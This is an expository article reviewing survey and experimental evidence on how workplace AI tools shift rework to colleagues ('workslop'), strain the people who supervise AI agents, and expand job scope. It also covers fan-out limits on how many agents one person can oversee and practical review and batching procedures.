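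Eliminating botsitting would be a poor goal. Employees who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, versus 33% for those who benefited least. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* acknowledges that checking and refining are part of responsible use. Repetition, such as explaining the same project to three tools, is the part worth cutting. In the survey, 60% of AI users said they ran the same prompt through several tools because the first answer wasn't good enough.

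A low figure for checking time can also mean people have stopped checking. On average, 39% of the workers surveyed said they sometimes delivered AI-assisted work they had not fully checked. If the analyst stopped checking the market review, she would save three and a half hours instead of three, but her colleagues would find the mistakes instead of her.

### Workslop

Researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab use the term "workslop" for AI output that looks finished but has too little substance to be useful. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* describes an online survey of 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States, run in August and September 2025, in which 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that each incident wasted an average of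 1 hour 56 minutes, that 15.4% of the work people receive is workslop, and that 53% of employees admitted sending some. According to the technology site Built In, 40% of workslop passed between colleagues of the same rank, 18% went up to managers and 16% came down from them.

BetterUp estimates the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. The annual figure is based on 40% of employees being affected (4,000 × $186 × 12 = $8.9 million). Some summaries give the $186 as a cost per employee, but the average across the whole workforce would be about $74 a month.

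Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, objects that the survey has no baseline for comparison. People sent each other bad documents before AI, and those who now send workslop might otherwise have written something just as poor themselves. The survey also covered bad AI work but not good, so it can't show whether colleagues lose more than they gain. Its question was broad, covering work that the recipient believed came from AI and that was unhelpful, poor or apparently low in effort, and it mentioned documents that were too long or sounded different from usual. Recipients may be wrong about where such documents came from.

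Liebscher, one of the workslop researchers, told the accountants' magazine AB that an incident takes about 20 minutes longer to deal with than if the sender had not used AI. By that estimate, recipients would have spent over an hour and a half on the document anyway, and AI is responsible for only about 17% of the 1 hour 56 minutes. Applying the same percentage to the cost reduces it from $186 to about $32 a month per affected employee, and from $9 million to about $1.5 million a year. The true cost could be higher if AI also leads people to send more bad documents. Respondents could also only guess how long the same document would have taken without AI.

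It is also unclear whether the two hours were spent on each incident, as BetterUp says. Collins describes the survey as asking how much time people had spent on workslop over the whole month. If the two hours were a monthly total, $186 would mean that an hour of work cost about $96, which seems high for ordinary desk workers. A later estimate fits the $186 better. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 38% of US desk workers had received workslop and estimated that it took them 3.4 hours a month. For 3.4 hours, $186 would correspond to about $55 an hour.

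In other surveys, recipients of AI-assisted work also reported losing time, though the estimates differ. Hinds and colleagues found that 77% of workers had corrected or redone AI-assisted work in the past month, but this took an average of only 19 to 23 minutes each time. At JetBrains, 55% of respondents had dealt with material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took a mean of 1.6 hours a week. JetBrains builds AI coding tools and its staff use them heavily, so other employers may see less of this. The survey also lacks a comparison with material written without AI.

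Technical staff at JetBrains said their coding agents saved them a median of 10 hours a week, which is much more than this lost time. However, the survey asked about the hours saved separately, so the figure excludes any time other people lost because of the agents. A company can also save time overall while the people who review everyone's work get busier. Among team leads, 73% had dealt with suspected AI material, compared with 50% of other staff, and the leads reported no greater benefit from AI.

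### Recording rework and stopping losses

An employer can measure the transfer itself without much paperwork. The procedures below are inferences from the surveys, and their numbers are starting points.

Each month, someone who knows the subject reviews ten randomly chosen finished documents made with AI and ten similar ones, also chosen at random, made without it. The reviewer traces the main figures to their sources, notes any mistakes and records how long it would take to make each document usable. The documents made without AI provide the comparison that the workslop survey lacked. The full range of results is more informative than the average. If nine documents need five minutes of repair each and the tenth needs six hours, the average is about 40 minutes, although no document needs close to that. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical analysis of how AI affects the flow of work, likewise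 recommends that productivity studies report the full spread of times and include later rework.

Recipients should keep the log of rework, because the sender often never learns that anything was wrong. For two weeks every quarter, they note the document, the minutes they spent on it beyond normal reading and what they had to fix. They should log all poor work, whether or not they think AI produced it, so that they don't have to guess or blame AI for an ordinary bad report. The entries should stay out of appraisals, because staff already have a reason to hide their AI use. Choudhuri and colleagues point to research showing that people who disclose it can lose colleagues' trust and appear less competent.

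Most recipients already want the sender to answer for the quality of the work. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 1,534 employees at Microsoft and asked what counts as good or bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them. In 64% of the roughly 990 usable answers, respondents said that the sender should read and verify the work first. In about 22%, they expected the sender to understand it well enough to explain and defend it. Some objected to labels asking the recipient to check AI-generated content, which one described as "subcontracting the work to ME". Running the document through a second AI tool did not necessarily count as a review, since recipients could have done that themselves.

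For important documents, Choudhuri and colleagues propose attaching a short summary to the work. It names the person accountable and describes what AI contributed, what someone has checked, which questions remain open and what the recipient should do. A rough draft is then acceptable as long as the sender labels it as one. For a routine email, such a summary would take more time to write than it saves.

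More checking by the sender can save the team time overall. Suppose the analyst spends another hour on the market review, tracing the figures and cutting it to five pages. Her own saving falls from three hours to two. If her colleagues then lose one hour instead of three and a half, the team gains an hour a week instead of losing half an hour. She knows where the figures came from, so she can probably check them faster than four people who don't.

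If a use of AI still loses time after a month of better checking, the team should drop that use, but not necessarily the assistant, which may save plenty of time on other tasks such as meeting notes. A loss of a few minutes in a small sample could easily be chance, and a slower process may be worth keeping if it catches expensive mistakes. The employer should also ask whether anybody needs the document. If colleagues only want the five most important figures, the analyst can send those instead of using AI to produce a twelve-page report.

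### How an unrecorded transfer shows itself

The clearest sign is that people finish their own part sooner but the work as a whole is not finished any sooner. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of online discussions among software developers, quotes people who say they write code faster but their teams take longer to review it. The discussions can't show how common this is, since people with complaints are more likely to join them, but the mechanism applies to any work that needs someone's approval.

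*Queue & AI* models a tool that speeds up first drafts but leaves some errors that get past review and need correcting later. For example, a manager has 15 hours a week to review an analyst's reports, and each review takes 45 minutes, so she can do 20. When the analyst wrote ten reports a week, reviewing them took half that time. With AI, the analyst writes twenty, which just fits. If two of them come back with mistakes each week and need a second review, the manager has 22 reviews to do and falls behind by two every week. After ten weeks, a new report waits a full week before she gets to it, even though the analyst still writes each one in half the time.

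Other signs are easier to see in the team than in its software:

- Documents get longer, but the decisions that depend on them come no sooner.
- Recipients quietly rebuild tables or rewrite sections, because that is quicker than sending them back.
- Team leads and specialists work later, while the people who send them work report large savings.
- Colleagues start looking for stock phrases, ask whether the sender has read the document, or recheck everything from one person. In the Microsoft survey, 15% of the answers described looking for such traces of AI or complained about output that nobody had reviewed.
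- People use AI to summarise documents that a colleague used AI to expand.

A manager who sees several of these should start the rework log with the people who receive the most documents, even if they hardly use AI themselves.

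## Limiting the mental strain of supervising AI

The time a person spends checking AI output does not show how tiring the work is. When an AI agent writes an analyst's reports, it also takes over the routine parts, so the analyst spends nearly all her time judging its output.

Judging an agent's work takes sustained attention because most of its sentences are right and the supervisor can't tell in advance which ones aren't, so she has to check them all equally carefully. Supervising several agents also requires her to switch between tasks. If she reviews a report on shipping while another agent works on steel prices, she has to recall her instructions, the sources and the client's wishes each time she changes subject. Someone who writes a report builds up that knowledge gradually and keeps it until the report is finished.

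She is also responsible for conclusions she did not reach. If a client questions a figure in a report she wrote, she probably remembers where it came from. If an agent wrote the report, she has to trace the figure beforehand or risk being unable to explain it.

### The ironies of automation

The problem is much older than AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes operators who supervised automatic control systems in industrial plants. Designers automated the tasks they could and left operators an arbitrary mix of the rest, often including the most difficult. Employers installed the systems because they did the job better than people, then asked people to check that the systems were doing it properly. Operators also lost skills they no longer practised, but needed those skills most when something unusual went wrong and they had to take over.

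Bainbridge cited watchkeeping research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A more reliable system can therefore be harder to supervise. An analyst will stay alert if one report in three contains a serious mistake, but if only one in fifty does, she may read for weeks without finding any and become more likely to miss the next one.

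The analyst in an office can read at her own pace and take a break, whereas a plant operator in a control room has to respond to a process that keeps running. So the half-hour limit may not apply to the analyst, but the loss of practice probably does.

### BCG's survey on "brain fry"

In January 2026, BCG surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large US companies about the strain of working with AI. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, Harvard Business Review, March 2026) presented the results. Among AI users, 14% said they had ever experienced mental fatigue from excessive use or oversight of AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity", according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026).

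The 14% figure depends heavily on the question's wording. "Ever" includes people who felt this fatigue once as well as those who feel it daily, and people could say yes only if they also accepted that AI had caused it. The researchers chose the label "brain fry" and wrote the definition themselves. It is not a diagnosis or an established scale, so employers can't compare the result with rates of burnout or fatigue from other surveys.

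ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* gives rates of "brain fry" of 26% in marketing, 19% in human resources, 18% in software development and about 9% among managers. Workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose use required little. In *'AI brain fry' is real*, Rogelberg (2026) gives reading and interpreting AI-written text as an example of high oversight, and using an agent to complete administrative tasks as an example of low oversight. People who felt that AI had increased their workload were also more likely to report brain fry. The researchers' explanation is that high oversight and added workload both make employees answerable for more results in the same amount of time.

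Survey respondents also rated how productive they felt on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.3 with one AI tool, 3.8 with two, 4.1 with three and 3.7 with four or more, according to Isarta's *Brain Fry*. Rogelberg writes that productivity "plummeted" beyond three tools, but people with four or more still rated themselves above those with one. Because the question was about different tools, the ratings are not evidence for a limit of three agents.

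People who reported brain fry also reported 33% more decision fatigue, 11% more minor errors and 39% more major errors than those who didn't, according to UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business* (2026). ITPro instead says that 33% of people with brain fry had decision fatigue. UNLEASH interviewed one of the researchers, Gabriella Kellerman, so its version is probably right. Of those with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others.

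Workers who used AI to take over routine, repetitive tasks reported less burnout, but not less mental fatigue, according to the CHRO Association's *Patterns in AI Use*. Kellerman told UNLEASH that an employer who looks only for burnout will miss brain fry, because burnout questionnaires measure emotional and physical exhaustion. She also says brain fry goes away when people take a break. A team could therefore have good burnout scores even though its members can't think clearly by late afternoon. Asking them a few questions about mental demand after typical tasks is more likely to reveal this than a burnout questionnaire.

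Respondents answered this survey only once. Demanding jobs may require both more oversight of AI and more mental effort for other reasons, and someone who is exhausted by a reorganisation may blame the new software. BCG also sells advice on how to introduce AI. The results are a good reason to check on people who oversee a lot of AI output, but an employer can't assume that halving the oversight would reduce their fatigue by any particular amount.

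### What studies of software developers found

Developers have used AI heavily for longer than most other office workers. For *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026) had 22 developers at the software company SAP record what they worked on during three ordinary working days in 2025 and rate the cognitive load of each task on a seven-point scale. For development work, such as coding, testing and reviewing, the average load was 4.72 with AI and 4.14 without it, a small to moderate difference (0.34 standard deviations). They rated their productivity at 3.93 with AI and 3.72 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

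Developers felt much more productive when they found the AI helpful, but their tasks were not clearly less demanding. The average load was 4.70 when they found it helpful and 4.88 when they didn't. They judged AI unhelpful in only about 12% of the development tasks they used it for, so this comparison could have missed a real difference.

Developers give more favourable answers when researchers ask about AI in general. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional developers in October 2024 and again six months later. Participants rated the effect of AI on their cognitive load from 1, much worse, to 5, much better. On average, they reported a benefit both times, with a score of 3.75 in the first survey and 3.56 in the second. In both surveys, 84% said that AI made them more productive.

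However, Vella and Blincoe found signs that the experience was getting worse for some people. They asked about cognitive load, the speed of feedback and "flow" (the ability to concentrate without interruption). Among people who answered both surveys, the share who said that AI had worsened at least one of these rose from 14% to 27%, mostly because of flow. One participant wrote, "I now find myself switching context more often". The average ratings for load and flow also worsened, but by so little that it could be chance, while the rating for feedback improved. Changes in these ratings were not significantly related to changes in perceived productivity, so a manager who asks only whether people get more done could miss the decline.

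People may not notice the extra effort. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, asked 20 computer science students to read six pieces of code, three with access to the chatbot Gemini and three without. Every three to five seconds, a small motor vibrated on the student's shoulder or arm, and the student pressed a button. People respond more slowly when their minds are busier. Reaction times were 11.2% longer with AI, even after the researchers removed the periods when students were typing to the chatbot. The students' ratings of their workload on the NASA Task Load Index did not change significantly, and they answered questions about the code equally well in both conditions.

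Students who had used the chatbot while reading code still reacted 6.9% more slowly during the quiz that followed, when nobody could use AI. White and colleagues attribute this to mental load carried over from the reading. Another explanation is that students who had relied on the chatbot's summary had to work out the code during the quiz. About a quarter said they had mostly read the AI's explanations instead of the code.

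The experiment is weaker evidence that people misjudge their own load. The researchers had 8,048 reaction times but only about 120 questionnaire answers, so they could have missed a modest change in how the students felt. The students also read at most 70 lines or so at a time, with a chatbot on a second screen. An experienced developer working in a familiar program might find the same tool less distracting.

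### Do people give AI the harder tasks?

The higher load at SAP may arise because developers turn to AI for difficult tasks. Tasks done with AI would then be more demanding on average, even if the tool made every one of them easier. Suppose a hard task has a load of 6 by hand and 5 with AI, and an easy one has a load of 4 by hand. A developer who uses AI only for the hard tasks will report a load of 5 with AI and 4 without, although AI has lowered her load. She could also correctly say in a general survey that AI makes her work less demanding.

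Brandebusemeyer and colleagues have some evidence for this. They also gave the SAP developers set tasks of roughly comparable difficulty, some with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and some without. Developers who used only its code suggestions or only its chat rated their workload lower than when they had no AI. Those who used both in one task did not, perhaps because switching between them took effort, or because people tried both when they were stuck. When developers chose the tasks themselves, AI use was associated with a higher load.

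*Beyond Productivity* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the SAP data, controlling for task type and duration. The load was still about one point higher with AI. But the researchers did not measure task difficulty, so 40 minutes on a routine change counted the same as 40 minutes on an obscure fault.

Evidence also suggests that checking AI output adds load by itself. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Tang and others, in which developers validated and repaired AI-generated code. Those who knew the code came from AI had a higher cognitive workload than those who had not been told. The experiment by White and colleagues also supports this, since each piece of code went to some students with AI and to others without. Some of the gap at SAP probably comes from harder tasks and some from supervising AI, but nobody has measured how much.

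*The Illusion of Relief* (Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the overall effect open, concluding that mental work moves towards oversight but that it "remains undetermined" whether the total rises or falls. The paper draws on a survey of 44 people in software development at nine organisations, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. More than half saved at least four hours a week, while 34% found prompting difficult and time-consuming, and 36% said that excessive rounds of revision required more review. The survey did not measure cognitive load, so total mental work could still have fallen.

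An employer can partly measure how AI affects its own staff's mental load. Staff rate each task's difficulty from 1 to 5 before deciding whether to use AI, then rate the load afterwards. Comparing tasks done with and without AI only where the difficulty ratings match removes much of the distortion caused by staff choosing when to use it. Choosing at random which tasks get AI would remove more of that distortion, if staff are willing.

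### Answering for work one did not write

Responsibility is harder to measure, and the best account of it comes from interviews. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* reports interviews with 21 people at a large Danish software company, held a year after it had started promoting AI. The interviewees described what the researchers call accountability anxiety. To answer for AI-generated work, they had to reconstruct enough of its reasoning to understand it, an effort that doesn't show in the finished product.

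The company had appointed "AI ambassadors" and expected staff to assess themselves against a model of AI maturity. This pressure, along with unclear rules about AI, made the strain worse. Few interviewees opposed AI, and some who used it extensively also felt strain, so a campaign to win over sceptics would not have solved the problem. The researchers recommend that employers set clearer rules and recognise verification as legitimate work. Interviews at one company can't show how common the problem is.

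In the survey by Dasanayake and colleagues, 73% said that developers should be accountable for AI-generated code, but only 52% said that experts reviewed AI outputs individually. This suggests a possible gap between responsibility and review. Some of the outputs that experts didn't review individually may have been low-risk or covered by automated tests, but where they were neither, someone is accountable for work that nobody has properly read.

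### How many agents can one person supervise?

Researchers who study robots have a formula for a similar question. They call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used it as one measure of how much attention robots demand, and Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, developed it further. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, on supervising several drones, gives the formula in a form that also works for AI agents:

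number of agents = unattended time ÷ attention time + 1

Unattended time is how long an agent can work before it needs a person. Attention time is how long the person then needs to review its work and get it going again. If each agent runs for 20 minutes and needs 5 minutes of attention, an analyst can supervise 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5 agents. While the first agent is running, she has time to deal with the other four, and she returns to the first just as it finishes.

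With five agents, the analyst has no time left for a phone call, a difficult problem or a cup of tea. *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007) offers a more realistic limit. Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles. Performance fell significantly with 16, and they concluded that being busy 70% of the time was a valid threshold for predicting such a decline. For the analyst, 70% of five agents is 3.5, so she should run no more than three.

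| Agents | Attention needed every 25 minutes | Share of her time | Reviews in seven hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 minutes | 40% | 34 |
| 3 | 15 minutes | 60% | 50 |
| 4 | 20 minutes | 80% | 67 |
| 5 | 25 minutes | 100% | 84 |

Even three agents would mean about 50 reviews a day, which few people could do well if each covered a different subject. The 70% threshold comes from a simulation and concerns performance. Nobody has shown that people can review AI output for 70% of every working day without wearing out.

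The result also depends heavily on the attention time, which people easily underestimate. If the analyst needs another two minutes to remember what each agent was doing, her attention time rises to seven minutes. The formula then gives 20 ÷ 7 + 1, or about 3.9, and 70% of that is 2.7, so her limit drops from three agents to two. To get a usable figure for attention time, she should time about ten complete reviews, including corrections and new instructions.

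The fan-out formula treats all agents as alike, but real tasks vary. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that this variation and the order in which a person attends to robots both affect how many she can manage. In that analysis, the maximum number was always at least as high as the fan-out estimate. But a person at the fan-out limit is already busy all the time, so a higher maximum doesn't help an employer prevent strain. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) has since proposed a model whose predictions of how many robots a person can manage are more accurate than those of the common models based on unattended time.

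The formula also leaves out how much the analyst has to remember, which becomes a problem when agents run for longer. If an agent works for four hours and needs 30 minutes of review, the formula gives nine agents, or six at 70%. With six, the analyst would have to keep six unrelated projects in her head and spend two thirds of her day checking them. For unrelated tasks that require real judgement, two agents is a sensible starting point, or three if the tasks are similar. These numbers are a cautious guess that an employer should adjust after asking the people who do the work.

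An office agent that has finished a report can usually wait until after lunch for its supervisor, whereas a robot left unattended may drift off course. Leaving the agent idle does little harm, so supervisors rarely have a good reason to let its pace determine theirs.

### Procedures for reviewing AI output

Most advice comes from experience. In *Human Oversight and Overload*, Garousi (2026) proposes rules for software teams, based on work with industry partners and on eight sources, seven of them articles and posts by practitioners. Nobody has tested the rules in a trial, so a team should try them for a few weeks and drop those that don't help.

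**Each person should have a cap on open agents.** An agent should count towards the cap until someone has reviewed its work, not just until it stops running. Otherwise an analyst can keep within a limit of three while a dozen finished reports wait for review. Garousi also recommends capping the rounds of prompting before a person takes over by hand. Three rounds is a reasonable limit to try. Small, precise tasks also help because they are easier to review. One of Garousi's examples is a test for a single payment function rather than all the tests for a large banking application.

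**Reviewing in batches.** With three agents on a 25-minute cycle, one of them needs attention about every eight minutes. If the analyst turns off notifications, she can start all three at nine, work on something else until half past ten and then review their reports together. She gets fewer reports this way, but has 90 minutes to concentrate. Garousi also recommends reviewing at fixed times and keeping review separate from drafting. Rogelberg reports similar advice from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who suggest doing AI tasks in one block of the day and pausing before a difficult decision. Because attention fades, the review periods should be short, with a break after perhaps 45 minutes.

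**Match the checking to the cost of a mistake.** Checking everything equally carefully wastes attention on work that hardly matters. A full check is worth the time if

chance of a mistake × share of mistakes the check catches × cost of a mistake > time the check takes

Suppose 4% of an agent's documents contain a mistake, and a ten-minute check catches three quarters of them. If a mistake in an internal summary costs a colleague 20 minutes, checking saves an average of 0.04 × 0.75 × 20 = 0.6 minutes per summary, so checking a few at random is enough. If a wrong price in a contract takes 40 hours to sort out, checking saves an average of 72 minutes per contract, so somebody should read every one. Work always needs a full check if a mistake in it could injure someone or wrongly deny them money, because lost working time doesn't properly measure the harm. Garousi would also have a senior person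 review AI-generated code that affects security or the basic structure of a system.

The random checks have to continue even when the results are good, because the 4% can change with a new model or a new type of task. If mistakes become very rare, the team can add a few known ones to the documents to see whether reviewers still catch them. Airports do something similar when they add fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage. Staff should know about these tests in advance, and the results should stay out of their appraisals, or the tests will add to the strain.

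**Reviewers can rotate.** Garousi advises against long sessions of AI-heavy work and suggests alternating it with other tasks. One analyst could review in the morning and another in the afternoon. Both should still write some reports by hand, which gives them a rest from judging and keeps up the skills they need to recognise a bad report. Because a new reviewer has to learn the background, it makes sense to rotate between projects and leave each report with the same person from start to finish.

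Whoever signs off a piece of work needs the time to read it and the authority to reject it. If a manager wants twenty reports approved by Friday and there is time to check only twelve, the manager should decide what happens to the other eight. Otherwise, the reviewer becomes responsible for a risk she did not choose.

### Signs that a reviewer has too much to supervise

The person concerned may be the last to notice, so colleagues and managers should watch for changes like these:

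- Reviews get faster although the documents are just as long and as difficult, or most approvals come in a rush at the end of the day.
- A reviewer can't explain the main conclusion of something she approved the day before.
- She makes more small mistakes, puts off simple decisions or has to leave her desk because she can't think.
- Unfinished projects accumulate. Rogelberg quotes the software founder Francesco Bonacci, who described how AI left people with so many half-finished projects that they could no longer make sense of them.
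- People need more rounds of prompting, spend longer on each document or throw away more of what they get. Garousi suggests these as possible indicators of strain, but they can also mean that the tool is bad at the task.
- Ratings of mental demand rise while people still say that AI makes them more productive.

One of these in a busy week isn't a concern. If several last for two weeks, the quickest remedy is to lower the cap on open agents, for example from four to two. Renegotiating the deadline or the number of reports is up to the manager. If the reviewer recovers within a few days, the number of agents was probably the problem. If she doesn't, the cause may be something a lower cap can't fix, such as burnout or too much other work.

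## Keeping job scope and working hours within limits

Capping the number of AI agents a person has open limits how much she supervises at a time, but her job can still grow. Employees often take on the extra work without being asked. A designer might start writing code because AI lets her, and an analyst might start one more report on her way to lunch.

Ranganathan and Ye (2026), in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, describe how this happened at a US technology company with about 200 employees. The company paid for commercial AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them. From April to December 2025, the researchers observed people at work two days a week, followed internal communication channels and held more than 40 interviews in engineering, product, design, research and operations. Ye told Laura Counts, a writer for UC Berkeley's business school, that they had started without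 a hypothesis about whether AI adds to work or reduces it. In the interviews, she asked people what they now attempted that they wouldn't have before, where their time went and how they felt at the end of the day.

Harvard Business Review published the article in February 2026, and the American Association for Physician Leadership has reprinted it in full.

### How the work grew

People took on tasks that used to belong to someone else. Product managers and designers began writing code, researchers did engineering work, and staff across roles attempted things they would once have outsourced, put off or avoided. They described this as "just trying things", but their jobs grew as a result, and some of the added work might previously have justified hiring another person. Engineers also had more to do, because they had to review and correct their colleagues' code, coach them and finish what they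 had left half done. Much of this help happened in chat messages or at someone's desk, so a manager who counted only finished tasks would have missed it.

Work also spread into breaks and evenings. Employees wrote prompts during lunch, in meetings and while waiting for a file to load. Some sent a "quick last prompt" before leaving their desks so that the AI could carry on. Typing a line to a chatbot felt more like chatting than working, and some employees noticed only later that their breaks no longer refreshed them.

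Third, people did several things at once. An engineer might write code by hand while AI produced another version, or run several agents in parallel. Others returned to long-postponed tasks because AI could "handle" them in the background. People felt they had a partner and were making progress, but they also switched constantly between tasks, checked AI output and accumulated unfinished work.

### From extra output to higher expectations

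Ranganathan and Ye think these habits reinforce each other. AI speeds up some tasks, and people come to expect that speed. To keep up, they rely more on AI, which lets them attempt a wider range of work, and this fills their days further. Expectations rose largely because everyone could see what colleagues were now producing, not necessarily because managers demanded more.

Suppose the analyst uses some spare time in January to add a set of charts to one client's report. The client is delighted. By March, the sales manager is showing the charts to other clients, and by June all ten regular clients expect them every week. Each set takes half an hour with AI, so she now has five more hours of work a week. Nobody decided to add this work to her job, and if she stopped, ten clients would think the service had got worse.

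Workers find it hard to notice this growth as it happens. Ye told Counts that people spoke of momentum and new abilities when they described particular moments with AI, but felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off when they looked back on their work as a whole. One engineer had expected to save time and work less, but concluded, "You just work the same amount or even more".

### How far the findings apply

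This research is good evidence of how jobs can grow, but only weak evidence of how often that happens. It covers one company and has no comparison group, so a new product or an unfilled vacancy could also have made people busier. Ranganathan and Ye call the research "in-progress". They use words like "many" and "some" without saying how many people described each pattern, and they give no figure for the change in hours. No full paper or direct replication seems to have followed by December 2026.

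Other studies support parts of the account. JetBrains also left the use of coding agents up to its staff, and the 44 descriptions of newly possible work in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* closely resemble the first pattern. Of these, 36% concerned unfamiliar code, programming languages or fields, and 25% concerned tasks people would otherwise have put off or handed to someone else. In answer to a survey question about what kind of value the week's tasks had created, 59% chose experiments and learning that had not yet brought tangible value.

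At the company that set out to double its output, He and colleagues found that managers increased their coding the most. After adopting AI, the 42 managers submitted about 86% more code changes a month, compared with 27% to 42% more for engineers, depending on their grade. The researchers suggest that AI let managers who had written little code contribute more. The total number of changes needing approval roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check.

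However, the claim that AI "consistently" intensifies work goes too far. At JetBrains, 51% of technical staff who used agents said their cognitive load had fallen, while 31% said it had risen. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, found that 83% thought agents had reduced their workload and 72% thought agents had reduced the mental effort of their tasks, although the developers also described supervising agents as demanding. Both surveys may have missed people who gave up agents because they found them exhausting, but that is unlikely to explain majorities this large. Trying new things can also be a pleasure, and one JetBrains employee valued being able to attempt things "that I was scared to try".

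### What Danish workers did with the time

Humlum and Vestergaard found that 85% of the chatbot users they surveyed in Denmark put saved time into other job tasks. By contrast, Royle (2026) reports that in a survey by Zoom, which sells meeting software, 76% of AI users said they saved at least 30 minutes a day, and most stepped away from their desks instead of taking on more tasks. The Danish survey is much larger, represents its occupations better and isn't tied to a product, so it is the safer guide to what happens when an employer doesn't specify how staff should use the time they save.

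Entirely new tasks are less common. Among users whose employers encouraged chatbots, provided them or trained staff to use them, about 17% said that chatbots had given them new kinds of tasks. The share was about 8% where employers did none of these things. Most of the 85% were therefore probably doing more of the work already in their jobs. This growth is harder to spot because their job descriptions still look up to date.

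About 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content, such as drafts and ideas. Another 35% involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and 26% involved fitting the tools into the workplace, for example by writing a policy on their use. Some of this work falls on people who don't use AI. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new work, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI.

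The difference between 8% and 17% doesn't prove that employers caused the new tasks by promoting AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a paper on European workplaces, points out that people who adopt AI may work in firms that are changing their processes anyway, or in jobs where they can choose their own tasks. It contrasts the Danish answers with the Copilot trial, which found no detectable change in participants' tasks. But few of their close colleagues had the tool, so the trial could hardly have detected a rise in expectations caused by people seeing what others produce.

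### "AI practice" and the evidence for its parts

Ranganathan and Ye doubt that asking employees to regulate themselves will work. They recommend that companies develop an "AI practice", by which they mean shared norms for how to use AI, when to stop and how far jobs may expand. It has three parts:

- **Intentional pauses.** Before a major decision becomes final, someone has to put forward one counterargument and explain how the decision serves the organisation's goals.
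- **Sequencing.** The team collects AI output and other non-urgent updates and deals with them at natural breaks. It also protects periods in which nobody interrupts.
- **Human grounding.** People set aside time to talk to colleagues, in short check-ins or shared reflection.

The researchers based the proposal on what they observed, and nobody has tested it as a package. There have been experiments with similar measures for email, breaks and working time, but not with AI agents.

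Kushlev and Dunn (2015), in *Checking email less frequently reduces stress*, tested batching by asking 124 adults to check email no more than three times a day for one week and as often as they could for another, in random order. People checked about 5 times a day in the limited week and 13 times in the other. In the limited week, they felt less distracted by email (an effect of 0.51 standard deviations) and less stressed (0.37). Perceived productivity barely differed (0.12).

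The fall in stress was consistent but small, from 1.55 to 1.46 on a scale from 0 to 4. About two thirds of the participants were students, and all had some freedom over when they checked email. The comparison also exaggerates the benefit, because in the other week participants had to keep their inbox open and their alerts on, which is worse than the way many people normally work.

A test in a real workplace was less encouraging. Wijngaards, Pronk and Burger (2022), in *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?*, followed 112 employees of a Dutch financial services company. Four teams were advised to check email three times a day for a month, while three teams carried on as usual. The company assigned teams by location rather than at random. Only 53 people answered both the first survey and the one right after the month ended. Among them, exhaustion changed by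 0.29 points more favourably in the batching teams, on a scale from 1 to 7, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Another of the paper's tests gave a clearer result but didn't adjust for how exhausted each group had been at the start. Two weeks later, the difference had shrunk to 0.11 points and could easily have been due to chance.

The average effect of batching on exhaustion combines very different results for people who felt they had to answer quickly and people who didn't. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far their organisation expected quick replies. In the statistical model that includes this rating, the effect is −1.61 + 0.28 × the rating.

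| Expectation of quick replies | Estimated effect on exhaustion |
|---|---|
| 2 (weak) | −1.05 points |
| 4 | −0.49 points |
| 6 (strong) | +0.07 points |

With so few people, the exact numbers are unreliable, and the pattern weakened when the researchers also accounted for email volume and other factors. It is still plausible, because if the analyst's clients expect an answer within the hour, closing her inbox gives her something else to worry about. In the Dutch company, 71% of participants said quick replies were expected, and when asked why they had not kept to three checks a day, 72% mentioned clients.

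Batching helped most among people who received at least 25 emails a day. Someone with one AI agent that finishes a task twice a day will probably gain little from batching, but someone with three agents that report every few minutes might gain more.

**Short breaks.** *Give me a break!*, a meta-analysis of studies of very short breaks, found that they raised energy by 0.36 standard deviations and reduced fatigue by 0.35, across nine studies each. The effect on performance, across 15 studies, was 0.16 and not statistically significant. Breaks are therefore worth protecting for employees' well-being, but managers shouldn't count on higher output to make up for the time. This supports keeping lunch breaks free of AI prompts. It has little bearing on pauses to think up a counterargument before a decision, because those are work rather than rest.

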